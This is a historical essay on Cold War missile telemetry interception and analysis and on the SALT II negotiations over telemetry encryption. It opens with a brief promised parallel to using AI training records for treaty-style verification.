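# Missile telemetry encryption disputes in SALT II and START verification, and the parallel with AI records

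## What missile telemetry is and why arms treaties came to rely on it

Missile telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile's instruments radio to the ground during a test flight. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each intercepted the other's telemetry, at first to learn what the other was building and then, from the 1970s, to check compliance with treaties that limited the weapons. Anyone who could read the signals well enough to check a treaty could also learn a great deal that no treaty covered, and the side doing the testing could prevent the other from reading the signals by encrypting them. How much encryption was acceptable became one of the most contentious questions in negotiating SALT II, the strategic arms limitation treaty of 1979. Soviet encryption contributed to American charges of cheating in the 1980s, and two later strategic arms reduction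 treaties, START and New START, required each side to hand over data. Records of how companies train and run AI systems may raise a similar difficulty if governments ever use them to check compliance with rules on AI.

### What engineers measure in flight

Engineers can study a rocket engine at length on a test stand, but a missile in flight is soon hundreds of kilometres away, and little of it comes down in one piece. Once the cable between missile and launch pad drops away, the designers have only telemetry to go on, according to Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret CIA article of 1964. The test crew needs some of the measurements immediately. For example, they may have to destroy a missile that strays off course, as Bernard (2004) explains in *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a declassified history from the National Security Agency (NSA, the American agency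 that intercepts foreign signals). The engineers later use the full set of measurements to work out how the missile performed.

Many of the instruments sit in and around the engines. On a liquid-fuelled missile, turbine-driven pumps force liquid fuel and a liquid oxidizer (which supplies oxygen for burning) into the engine. Engineers want to know the pressure on both sides of each pump, the turbine's speed, each liquid's flow rate, the level in each tank and the pressure in the chamber where the liquids burn. Bernard's drawing of an instrumented missile also includes the angles of the steering surfaces, the temperature and vibration of the autopilot, and the wear on the engine's throat. Accelerometers record how quickly the missile is gaining speed. Some traces also mark events, such as a spent stage dropping off or the manoeuvre that releases a warhead.

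A missile can send all these measurements on one radio signal. A transducer turns each pressure, temperature or position into an electrical value, and onboard equipment combines the values into the signal, with a separate channel for each measurement. In a common arrangement, the transmitter sends a reading from each channel in a fixed order and then starts again. Engineers call one complete round a frame. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War had a nine-channel system. The first two Soviet telemetry signals that American listeners recorded, in the summer of 1956, had 16 and 48 channels, and the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) gave 40 to 60 as the usual number.

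In Brandwein's day, ground stations recorded the channels on long strips of paper, one line per channel. A tank not in use gave a flat line, a heater switching on gave a step, and a battery running down gave a slope. The missile's engineers had a key showing which measurement each line represented, and calibrations for converting its height into units of pressure or flow. Foreign listeners had neither, but Brandwein and his colleagues knew what to look for because every flight requires certain basic measurements, including acceleration and chamber pressure. They learned to estimate a missile's weights from signals that listening posts around the Soviet Union had picked up.

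### The parts of a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts most of the way to its target. The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. SALT II equates that distance with the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. For a submarine-launched missile, the threshold is 600 kilometres.

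Both kinds of missile have stacked stages, each with its own engine. A stage drops away once it has burnt its propellant (its fuel and oxidizer). The front section sits on top and holds one or more reentry vehicles, each of which carries a warhead back through the atmosphere and must survive the trip.

By the time of SALT II, many missiles carried several reentry vehicles that could each go to a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). They are released by the dispensing mechanism, usually called the bus, a small powered unit that separates from the last stage, aims at one target, releases a reentry vehicle, then shifts its course for the next. The bus may also release decoys and other devices meant to confuse missile defences, known in the treaty as penetration aids.

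Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, dispensing mechanism and penetration aids, while launch-weight is the weight of the whole missile on the pad. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes throw-weight as a measure of destructive capacity, since a missile with more of it can carry larger warheads or more of them. The State Department's *START Treaty* gives the limit as 3,600 metric tons in total for each side's deployed missiles. Drafters distinguished the rocket from its load by how much speed a section could add. Under START, a powered section that can add more than 1,000 metres per second is a stage. SALT II used the same figure to decide whether a device for aiming a single reentry vehicle counted towards throw-weight.

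### Why the treaties leaned on flight tests

In the 1970s neither side had inspectors on the other's missile bases. Each relied on what the treaties rather vaguely called "national technical means". These were its own satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and listening posts, which could observe the other side without entering its territory. The Congressional Research Service points out that both countries would have run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence.

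SALT I, the first agreement in the series, mostly limited the number of launchers. Satellites could count missile silos easily because silos are large and fixed in place. SALT II also restricted the characteristics of the missiles themselves, and a photograph does not show how heavy a payload a missile can carry.

Under the treaty text in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages, in the propellant type (liquid or solid) of any stage, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Satellites might be able to measure length and diameter. The United States had to calculate the rest from observed test flights and intercepted telemetry, the Washington Post explained, because the Soviet government would not disclose its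 missiles' specifications.

Five percent is a narrow margin to measure from outside. START later widened the margins to 10 percent for launch-weight and, for throw-weight, to a 21 percent increase combined with a change in the length of the first stage. SALT II also limited how much the permitted new missile could vary between launches, and the other side could confirm this only by following a series of tests. The missile's dimensions and weights could not vary by more than 10 percent from one launch to another over the last twelve of its first twenty-five launches, or over the last twelve before deployment if that came sooner.

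Warheads raised the same difficulty, because satellites cannot show how many reentry vehicles a missile in its silo carries. The negotiators therefore set the ceiling for each existing type at the largest number it had ever carried in a test. The list in SALT II gives ten for the Soviet RS-20, which Americans called the SS-18, and fourteen for the American Poseidon submarine missile. It gives seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three. The treaty also counted a release each time the bus went through the motions of aiming and releasing a reentry vehicle, even if it released nothing.

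START extended this reliance on tests to throw-weight. Its *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* starts from the weight a missile demonstrates in flight, whatever its designers intended. The most important facts were therefore about test flights, and telemetry was the most detailed record of a test flight that an outsider could get. According to the Congressional Research Service, it provides launch-weight, throw-weight, how long the engines burned, and how many times the missile manoeuvred to release a reentry vehicle, which is close to a list of what SALT II and START restricted.

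### What else the signal discloses

An intelligence service listening to the same broadcast had no reason to study only what a treaty limited. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), an NSA brochure for museum guides, lists twelve questions that American missile analysts faced. Only a few (how much weight a missile can lift, how far it can fly, what type of propulsion it uses) correspond closely to anything in a treaty. In the table below, the left column lists facts that a treaty may limit, and the right column groups some of the other questions under short headings. Entries in the same row are not paired.

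| Facts a treaty may limit | What the same signal also helps to disclose |
|---|---|
| Throw-weight | Accuracy: what guidance does the missile use, and how accurate is it? |
| Number of reentry vehicles released in a test | Reliability: how often can the boosters be expected to work? |
| Whether the missile is a new type (stages, liquid or solid propellant, dimensions, weights) | Fuel quality: what is the fuel made of, and how powerful are the engines? |
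| Range, which decides whether it counts as intercontinental | Design faults: what is going wrong in development? |
| Weight of the reentry vehicles | Pace: how fast is the programme moving? |

Militaries especially want to hide design faults from their rivals. Still, telemetry did not reveal all of this by itself. Bernard stresses that analysts had to combine it with radar, infrared and optical data. They could also make serious mistakes even with good recordings. CIA's *The Case of SS6* recounts how they misidentified the propellants of an early Soviet ICBM because of a ratio they had derived from telemetry, although they had signals from well before lift-off until impact.

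SALT II verification required less information about a missile's propellant than intelligence analysts wanted. For the treaty, it was enough to know whether each stage burned a liquid or a solid. Analysts also wanted to know the chemistry, and tried to infer it by comparing how fast the levels fell in the fuel and oxidizer tanks, because different oxidizers burn well in different proportions. The Congressional Research Service says more generally that verification may require narrower and more specific data than intelligence services want. Excess information is a convenient name for whatever a disclosure reveals beyond what is needed to judge compliance.

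The testing side could, to a degree, broadcast the relevant channels and hide the rest. START's telemetry protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires the parties to name and explain only those measurements that bear on a set list of facts, including the acceleration of the stages and the times at which they separate. But the acceleration record from which analysts estimate throw-weight also shows how the engines perform, so even a short list reveals some information beyond what compliance requires. Hiding the channels that have no bearing on compliance may also make the others harder to identify for a listener who has no key. Brandwein's analysts recognised chamber pressure partly because the small wobbles in its line matched those in the acceleration.

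The testing side could also stop others from listening altogether. A satellite can see a silo without its owner's consent, but telemetry is a signal that a country broadcasts for its own engineers, who don't need outsiders to be able to read it. Encryption scrambles the signal so that it looks random to outsiders but the testers can still recover the data. With encapsulation, a recorder on board stores the measurements instead of transmitting them, and the testers retrieve the recording after the flight. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification of compliance with the treaty. START later banned both practices for almost all tests.

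The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force that October. They signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides formally observed its major limits until 1986, according to the reference entry *SALT Treaties*. They signed START on 31 July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It ended on 5 February 2026, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September 2026, no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in effect, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

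## 1957 to 1974: intercepting telemetry and working out a missile's performance

On 20 June 1956 an American listening post at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, recorded telemetry from a Soviet missile for the first time. The short-range missile came from the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew its first ICBM from the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan (now better known as Baikonur), but Bernard lists no ICBM among the flights that telemetry stations detected that year. Over the next fifteen years or so, the United States built a network that could follow a Soviet test from launch to impact, and its analysts learned to estimate from the recordings how much a missile weighed and how much it could carry.

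### Stations, aircraft, ships and satellites

Telemetry signals travel in roughly straight lines, so a ground station can receive them only while the missile is above its horizon. No single station could cover a whole ICBM flight. Stations in Turkey, Iran and Pakistan were well placed to receive signals from the first few minutes, when the engines burn and the missile is still fairly near the launch site. The reentry vehicles came down at the other end of the Soviet Union, on the Kamchatka peninsula, within range of northern Japan and of Shemya, a small Alaskan island near the western end of the Aleutian chain.

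German rocket engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken east after the war came home in the early 1950s and reported that Soviet missiles might be using the V-2's telemetry system. In late 1954 a CIA electronics specialist argued that existing sites in Turkey could probably pick up signals from tests at Kapustin Yar, and followed this up with calculations. But the army unit at Sinop was originally ordered to look for a missile guidance signal in a different frequency band, and it never found one.

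Until early 1958, useful telemetry came only from Sinop, two other sites in Turkey and two types of aircraft. The CIA had set up a supposedly temporary station at the Shah of Iran's hunting palace, which was recording launches from Tyuratam by 1959. On Shemya, an army sergeant named Clampett built a receiving system in an unused hut. The army's site there picked up the first telemetry from a descending Soviet ICBM on 30 January 1958. Stations at Peshawar in Pakistan and Wakkanai in Japan began producing useful data in 1959.

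By Bernard's count, telemetry stations detected 18 Soviet missile and space events in 1956, 45 in 1957, 67 in 1958 and 91 in 1959. Most were intermediate-range missiles and vertical research shots, with only 4 ICBM flights in 1958 and 15 in 1959. Joseph Burke, an NSA manager, gave higher figures in a 1959 briefing (54 reported intercepts for 1956 and 150 for 1957), probably because several stations could each report the same flight.

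The network grew during the 1960s. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, which draws on the later chapters of Bernard's history, a second station in Iran opened in 1964, much closer to Tyuratam than any other American site. A large new station with antennas that could track a moving target began operating on Shemya in 1967.

Aircraft could get closer to a signal's source or receive signals from further over the horizon. In 1959 a U-2 spy plane on the Soviet-Iranian border recorded the first-stage flight of an ICBM, which ground stations could rarely do. The air force also sent up converted B-47 bombers under the name Tell Two, but they could not pick up signals from the first stages of launches from Tyuratam. One B-47 was collecting signals from the Voskhod 2 spacecraft in March 1965 while Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, according to The Space Review's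 *Front line on the TELINT Cold War*. Over the Pacific, navy jets flew from Shemya to meet the reentry vehicles, and by 1968 the air force had three larger aircraft, called Cobra Ball, that collected optical data as well as telemetry.

Two big tracking ships, the *General H.H. Arnold* and the *General Hoyt S. Vandenberg*, put to sea several times a year when an ICBM test seemed likely. Smaller destroyer escorts from Pearl Harbor tried to catch the reentry telemetry, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *The PONY EXPRESS*. These ships needed warning of a launch, which was hard to get. In one veteran's account, also published by the association, the ship's rolling wore out the motors of its satellite antenna, usually before the ship arrived on station, so the crew had to rely on short-wave radio. The warnings often came from intercepted Soviet communications. In 1964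 the Defense Department set up a centre, DEF/SMAC, to alert all the ships, aircraft and stations and to make a first assessment of each launch.

Satellites eventually removed much of the horizon problem. The first American satellites for intercepting telemetry, from 1963, flew in low orbits, so they spent little time over their targets. They also could not easily separate missile signals from other radio traffic. The Rhyolite satellites, launched in 1970 and 1973, were in very high orbits and could intercept signals almost continuously, even from a missile still on its launch pad.

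DEF/SMAC recorded 174 Soviet missile launches in 1964 and 1,045 in 1978. ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles made up 48 of the launches in 1964 and 108 in 1978, so most of the growth was in other missiles. Another declassified history, from the Department of Defense, gives only about 100 foreign missile and space launches for 1964. The two sources may count different things, and the DEF/SMAC figures are best taken as a rough guide.

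The ground stations depended on the goodwill of other governments. Pakistan's lease on the Peshawar site ran out in 1968, and the Americans had left by 1970. Civil war in Ethiopia forced a station there that listened to Soviet space probes to close. Operations in Turkey, the first country to host them, stopped for three years from 1975 after the United States imposed an arms embargo on the country. The Iranian revolution closed both stations in Iran in 1979. So a quarrel with a third country could take away some of the United States' ability to check a treaty, even if the Soviet Union changed nothing about its tests.

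### Soviet listening

The introduction to David's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) points out that most of the American record on tracking foreign missiles is still classified. Much less is public about what the Soviet Union collected from American tests. In April 1960 an American navy airship photographed a Soviet trawler, the *Vega*, within a mile of the submarine *George Washington*, which was testing dummy Polaris missiles south of Long Island. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Missile Tests* mentions the trawler's radar and presumed sonar, but not telemetry receivers. The photograph is good evidence that the Soviet Union wanted a ship there, but little evidence of what the ship recorded.

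In a brochure on Cold War telemetry, Bernard writes that both sides gained valuable information from each other's signals, and cites the SALT provisions protecting such collection as evidence. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on an American historian's reading of the treaties, not on Soviet records. Geography probably helped the Soviet side, because American long-range missiles flew over the Atlantic and the Pacific, where a ship in international waters could listen without a host country's permission.

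### From a recording to a set of measurements

Analysts received intercepted signals as tape recordings. Early stations used recorders that Ampex and the singer Bing Crosby's company had developed, originally so that Crosby could pre-record his weekly radio show. Analysts had to process the tapes in several steps before they could learn anything about a missile.

The first task was to establish that the signal was missile telemetry. Operators often did not know the frequency in advance, so they used receivers with a motor that swept steadily across a band. Missile signals were also rare. A 1969 CIA study found that only 1 percent of the electronic signals and data it surveyed concerned the performance of Soviet missiles, according to Smith in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*. Most of the rest came from radars and other military equipment.

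Next, the analysts matched the signal to a particular test by comparing it with radar tracks and intercepted communications from the test range, which could show when and from where a missile had been launched. They also tried to work out the purpose of the test, since engineers measure different things when testing a new guidance system than when testing a new engine.

The next step was to separate the channels. In the first Soviet systems, the transmitter sent short pulses and encoded each measurement in the exact timing of a pulse. Equipment on the ground measured the timing, sorted the pulses by their place in the frame, and produced one line for each channel.

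At that stage the analysts had dozens of wavy lines without labels or units. Brandwein compared the problem to studying a car from its dashboard dials alone. An engineer could soon tell that the car had a petrol engine, but would struggle to tell whether the engine was the size of a Volkswagen's or a Cadillac's.

Brandwein's analysts relied mostly on physics to work out which sensor each channel came from. They usually looked for acceleration first. When a rocket has constant thrust, its acceleration rises along a hyperbola as it burns propellant and gets lighter, and the analysts could test for that curve. Once they had found acceleration, they could look for the chamber pressure, which drives it. Engine shutdown was especially useful for identifying the remaining channels, because the pressures in the pipes and pumps fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine that drives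 the pumps takes four to eight seconds to coast to a stop.

The remaining step was to work out the calibrations, which the missile's engineers already had. An accelerometer on a missile standing on the pad registers gravity as one g, so a recording from before lift-off gives the acceleration scale for the whole flight. But the pad was below the horizon of every ground station, and the missile's signals reached them from there only when unusual atmospheric conditions bent the radio waves along the earth's surface. Otherwise the analysts had to use a computer to reconstruct the missile's path from its likely launch point, its speed and position at burnout, and an estimate of air resistance, and then fit the recorded acceleration to that path.

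Brandwein describes some ingenious ways of finding a missile's size from the same lines:

- Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's width and on the missile's acceleration. A slow wobble in the level reading could therefore give the width, provided that the tank was still fairly full.
- The pipe that carries propellant down past the lower tank vibrates rather like an organ pipe, with a lower note for a longer pipe. The pipe is about as long as the lower tank.
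- Larger engines seemed to take longer to lose pressure after shutdown. Brandwein considered this a rough guide, good enough to distinguish a very large engine from a medium-sized one.

Each result made the next one easier to work out, but any mistake in it carried over to the results that relied on it. For instance, once the analysts knew the length of one tank, they could calibrate a type of level gauge and then use it to measure tanks on other missiles.

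### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A missile's last stage is burning above the atmosphere with constant thrust F. Its acceleration a is the thrust divided by its mass m:

a = F / m

The thrust equals the mass of propellant burned each second (the flow, q) multiplied by the speed at which the exhaust leaves the engine (c):

F = q × c

The accelerometer reads 20 m/s² at one moment and 50 m/s² at shutdown, 84 seconds later. The masses at those two moments are qc/20 and qc/50, and the difference between them is the propellant burned in between, 84q. Dividing both sides by qc removes the flow from the equation:

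1/a₁ − 1/a₂ = (elapsed time) / c

The left side is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so c = 84 / 0.03 = 2,800 m/s.

The analyst now knows how fast the exhaust leaves the engine, but not what the missile weighs. The acceleration rose by a factor of 2.5, so the mass fell by the same factor. But a missile ten times as heavy, burning propellant ten times as fast, would give the same readings.

Brandwein read the mass ratio off a graph by extending the acceleration curve past engine shutdown. If the engine could keep burning until the missile had no mass left, the acceleration would become infinite, and the extended curve shows when that would happen. In this example it would happen 56 seconds after shutdown (2,800 / 50), so the mass at burnout is 56/84, or two thirds, of the propellant burned during the 84 seconds. In Brandwein's own illustration, the second stage burned for 145 seconds and the extended curve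 reached infinity 58 seconds later, which makes the burnout mass 40 percent of the propellant. The burnout mass is an upper limit on the payload because it includes the empty stage.

Converting the ratios to kilograms requires one absolute quantity from another source. Suppose the size of the tanks implies a flow of 100 kg/s. The thrust is then 280,000 newtons, and the mass at burnout is 280,000 / 50 = 5,600 kg. If the empty stage weighs 1,600 kg, the remaining 4,000 kg is the throw-weight.

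The 4,000 kg result depends on accurate values for the flow and the empty weight. The table shows how an error in one input changes the result.

| Mistake | Estimated throw-weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Empty stage 10 percent too light | 4,160 kg | +4 percent |
| Propellant flow 10 percent too high | 4,560 kg | +14 percent |
| Propellant flow 10 percent too high, with the empty stage estimated as a fixed share of the propellant | 4,400 kg | +10 percent |
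| Last acceleration reading 1 percent too high | 3,908 kg | −2 percent |
| Both acceleration readings 10 percent too high | 4,000 kg | none |

Leftover propellant can also make the payload estimate too high. If the stage shuts down with 84 kg still in its tanks and the analyst counts it as payload, the error is about 2 percent.

These errors matter because SALT II's 5 percent margin for throw-weight would be only 200 kg here, and a 10 percent error in the empty stage's weight would use up 160 kg of that. When an analyst compares two versions of a missile with the same last stage, the error affects both estimates equally and cancels out of the difference, but it does not cancel if the engineers have redesigned the stage.

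By the time the analyst has a throw-weight, the same few numbers have also disclosed the exhaust speed and the thrust, neither of which was on SALT II's list of restricted characteristics. The exhaust speed is a standard measure of how good an engine and its propellant are. (Engineers often divide it by the strength of gravity and call the result specific impulse, about 285 seconds in this case.)

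In principle, throw-weight can be calculated without knowing the engine's performance. As the last row of the table suggests, the burnout mass depends on the propellant flow and the ratio between the two acceleration readings, so an uncalibrated acceleration line would do. In practice, the flow is hard to determine. An analyst can convert a tank's volume into a weight of propellant only by knowing which propellant it holds, and Brandwein's analysts narrowed that down partly from the specific impulse. They therefore had good reason to work out the engine's performance first, even if they had cared only about throw-weight. The acceleration profiles that START later required would give a recipient much the same opportunity to work it out.

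### The SS-8 and the SS-6

Real estimates could have much larger errors than those in the table. In April 1961 the Soviet Union began testing an ICBM that the United States called the SS-8, and American analysts then argued about its size for more than three years. Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy* describes the dispute.

Some analysts expected a very large missile because the Soviet Union was already testing a smaller ICBM, the SS-7. In October 1961 the Soviet Union fired two missiles into the Pacific, and American sensors recorded brief optical data as one reentry vehicle glowed during its descent. Air force contractors used this data and the reentry telemetry to calculate the vehicle's drag, and from that estimated that it weighed about 25,000 pounds (11,300 kg), enough for a bomb of around 100 megatons. They assumed that the vehicle was a cone with a rounded tip. Other contractors objected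 that the estimate would be invalid if the vehicle had a more complicated shape, like the ones American designers favoured.

The other side relied on telemetry from the second stage. The signals closely resembled those from a known Soviet space stage whose engine had a thrust of about 65,000 pounds, far too little for such a heavy payload. The SS-8's second-stage engine also lost pressure within 0.16 to 0.18 seconds of shutdown. Among engines for which analysts had figures, this took between 0.09 seconds, for one with 16,000 pounds of thrust, and 0.54 seconds, for one with 1.5 million, so the SS-8's engine looked small. Those who believed the missile was big replied that the time depended on the design of the valves, and produced records of an American Atlas engine that had shut down in a fraction of its normal time after engineers changed a valve.

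Early in 1963 the official estimate put the warhead at about 3,500 pounds if the missile was small, or 17,500 if it was large. A panel of outside scientists favored the small missile that summer, and most of the agencies followed. In November 1964 the Soviet Union showed the missile in a parade, revealing its size. The reentry vehicle had to weigh between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds (1,400 to 1,800 kg), so the contractors' estimate had been more than six times too high.

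The analysts had gone wrong even with two kinds of data, because neither the optical data nor the telemetry could confirm the shape they had assumed. The panel also noticed that the evidence on the SS-7's size was hardly better than the evidence on the SS-8's, but nobody had argued about the SS-7 because analysts had been expecting a small missile.

The SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, was a better test of the analysts' work, because the Soviet Union exhibited the rocket at the Paris Air Show in 1967 and they could check a decade of estimates against it. Wonus found in *The Case of the SS-6* that the recordings had been good enough to work out the design accurately. Most of the mistakes came from filling gaps with assumptions based on American engineering practice. For example, telemetry indicated that both stages used the same engine, but analysts assumed that the first-stage engine was different,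 as it would be in an American rocket. As a result, they got the first stage's efficiency wrong, and therefore its structural weight.

They did get the payload right. Signals from the launch pad had given them a reliable scale for the second stage's accelerometer, and their figures for that stage's performance were sound. Checking a treaty limit on throw-weight would have depended mostly on those figures. But SALT II also restricted launch-weight, and their errors included the weight of the whole missile.

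## 1972 to 1979: negotiating the SALT II rule on encryption

In the SALT I interim agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" (Article V, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*). The article does not mention telemetry. Over the next seven years the two governments argued about whether encrypting a missile's telemetry counted as concealment, and the rule they signed in 1979 left much of that question open.

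SALT I did not make clear whether encrypting telemetry was a violation. Satellites could count the launchers it limited whether or not anyone could read telemetry. A government could therefore encrypt the data from all its missile tests and argue that it had not impeded verification of the agreement. But *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson 1979) reported that American officials held that neither side could conceal its missile development more rigorously than it had when it signed SALT I. On that reading, any new encryption was a breach, even if it hid nothing that SALT I restricted.

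The Soviet Union began encoding some of its telemetry channels in the mid-1970s, according to the Washington Post. Robinson adds that the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, the confidential body in which the two sides raised compliance questions, and that the encoding then stopped until 1978. However, the sources for Kaiser's *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (1979) said that Soviet tests had been uncoded until July 1978. Perhaps those sources ignored the early encoding because it was so brief or partial. If Robinson is right, a private complaint had worked at least once, even though no rule mentioned encryption.

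### The forbidden word

According to the Washington Post, for several years under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the American government forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry. They had to press for limits on "deliberate concealment measures" without saying which measures worried them most.

The U.S. government wanted to protect its intelligence methods. Asking the Soviet side to leave a particular channel uncoded would have disclosed that the United States could receive it, and probably that American analysts had worked out what it measured. Soviet engineers could then have hidden the measurements that the Americans found most useful. An anonymous American weapons expert told Robinson that something like this had already happened, and that the Soviet Union had been working on a way to recover recordings by parachute since discovering how heavily the United States relied on interception.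 The expert offered no proof, but the worry was reasonable.

A Soviet negotiator eventually used the word first, and the Americans could then discuss the subject openly. The Post does not name him or give a date. By the summer of 1977 telemetry encryption was on the agenda of the Special Coordination Committee, the White House group where Carter's senior advisers settled their positions for the talks.

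### What counted as a new missile

The amount of telemetry the United States could reasonably demand depended on what the treaty limited. The long argument over how to define a new type of missile was therefore also an argument about encryption, although the negotiators treated the two as separate items.

In June 1977 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, asked the White House committee whether a change in only the "front end" of a missile would make it a new one. The *Summary Report for Your Information and Reaction of the Special Coordinating Committee* (1977) records that the committee sent the question to a working group. A few weeks later it settled on a very strict definition of a new missile, set out in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The Americans then softened their position, and in July 1978 Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary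 of state, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States had made a "major move" towards the Soviet definition. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting shows that Vance still wanted limits on changes to individual stages and to the bus. The signed treaty has a shorter list of restrictions.

| Part of the missile | American position, summer 1977 | Signed treaty, June 1979 |
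|---|---|---|
| Booster | A new booster makes a new type | A different number of stages, a switch between liquid and solid propellant, or a difference of more than 5 percent in length, diameter or launch-weight makes a new type |
| Payload | Variations, such as more reentry vehicles, make a new type | A difference of more than 5 percent in throw-weight makes a new type; separate rules cover the number and weight of reentry vehicles |
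| Guidance | A change makes a new type | No limit |

Leaving guidance out of the definition of a new missile type directly affected encryption. The United States could have argued that it needed to read the guidance channels only if a new guidance system made a missile a new type. Robinson reports that Soviet negotiators cited accuracy as an example of data they should be free to encrypt. An American official told Robinson that this was no great loss, because the United States had a secret way of determining a missile's accuracy without telemetry. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the limit on new types only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

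Throw-weight mattered in several other parts of the treaty. The one new missile that each side could introduce had to be light, and the State Department's *1979 SALT II* (1979) identifies the Soviet SS-19 as the heaviest in that class. No missile of any type could exceed the throw-weight of the SS-18. A missile that already carried several reentry vehicles could not switch to lighter ones than it had used in tests. On some missiles with a single reentry vehicle, that vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, presumably to stop either side from testing a missile with one small warhead and plenty of room for more.

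### How small 5 percent was

The 5 percent rule was the hardest of these to check. In the previous section's invented example, the missile had a throw-weight of 4,000 kg, so the margin was 200 kg. The analyst's estimate was 56 times the propellant flow in kilograms per second, minus 1,600 kg for the empty stage. Even if every other input were exact, an error of 3.6 percent in the flow would shift the estimate by about 200 kg, the entire margin.

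Checking the rule also meant comparing two missiles, and each estimate could be wrong. Suppose two missiles are identical, but the analyst puts the flow 2 percent too high for one and 2 percent too low for the other. The estimates would be 4,112 kg and 3,888 kg, and the 224 kg difference would lead the analyst to conclude that the second missile was a new type. Only errors common to both missiles would cancel out. The later dispute over the Soviet SS-25 was about such a comparison with a missile from the 1960s.

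The treaty gave no starting figure for such comparisons. The data base that the two governments exchanged, reprinted in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lists numbers of weapons, such as 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers and 1,054 American ones, but no weights. Each side therefore had to estimate the throw-weight of the other's old missile as well as the new one.

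An exception made the task harder still by allowing a missile to be more than 5 percent lighter than its predecessor without becoming a new type, if the reduction came only from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids, together with less propellant. An analyst who found that a missile's throw-weight had fallen by 8 percent would also need to know what caused the reduction.

Telemetry was the main way to answer such questions, and some channels mattered much more than others. An official told Robinson that without the fuel-flow data, the United States would find it hard to determine range, throw-weight and launch-weight. Milburn and Watman, two Ohio State University researchers who considered the treaty verifiable, agreed in *SALT II: Verification* (1979) that fuel flow could be used to calculate all three, but called it only "one way" of doing so. They expected radar, infrared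 sensors and satellites to make up for part of any gaps in the telemetry, which is plausible for detecting an unfamiliar missile but less convincing for measuring a difference of 5 percent.

### From the July test to the December talks

In the summer of 1977, the White House committee decided to seek a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and encapsulation. CIA director Stansfield Turner reserved judgment on whether to propose it to the Soviets yet. The committee also discussed camouflage netting at the Tyuratam test range. Its members disagreed about whether the netting was a SALT I issue but agreed to raise it in the context of both SALT I and SALT II.

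On 29 July 1978 the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 and encrypted the signals from its reentry vehicle. Kaiser's sources said the missile was a version with one large warhead, which Soviet engineers had been having trouble with. If so, they had an ordinary military reason to encrypt the signals, though the encryption could still make a treaty harder to check. For the rest of the negotiations, American officials used "the 29 July practice" as their example of what the new treaty should forbid.

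Vance raised the subject in Moscow in late October. American officials said in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978) that the Soviet side had rejected a fairly mild proposal there for a written understanding about which test data each country could scramble. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the White House*, Vance told Carter that he had complained to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, of "backward movement" on telemetry and on a Soviet suggestion that every existing missile could carry ten reentry vehicles. The phrase implies that the Soviet position had earlier been closer to the American one, although Vance did not describe the earlier position.

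According to Beecher, Turner called for a total ban on encoding after the October meeting. He reportedly warned the White House that without one he would feel bound to tell the Senate how difficult the treaty would be to verify. This was a serious threat because the treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

Sources disagree about whether the United States ever formally proposed a total ban on encryption. The Washington Post reported in 1986 that the United States had not, mainly because American negotiators were sure the Soviet Union would refuse. One American participant later recalled that the American position was no encryption at all. The White House record of 1977 shows that the government once aimed for a complete ban, which may explain the participant's memory. But by December 1978 the Americans were defending a narrower text, which banned encryption only when it impeded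 verification.

When Vance and Gromyko began meeting in Geneva on 21 December, the Soviet side maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If that were true, encryption could never impede verification, and a promise not to impede it would not restrict Soviet encryption. The Americans therefore wanted Gromyko to accept a rule and to admit that encryption could violate it.

On the first day, as Vance understood him, Gromyko said the two sides could agree on a principle banning any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. The next morning, Gromyko stressed that the Soviet draft, which allowed encryption "provided" that it met a condition, committed his government to something. He also said the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes. But Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko had still not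 acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification.

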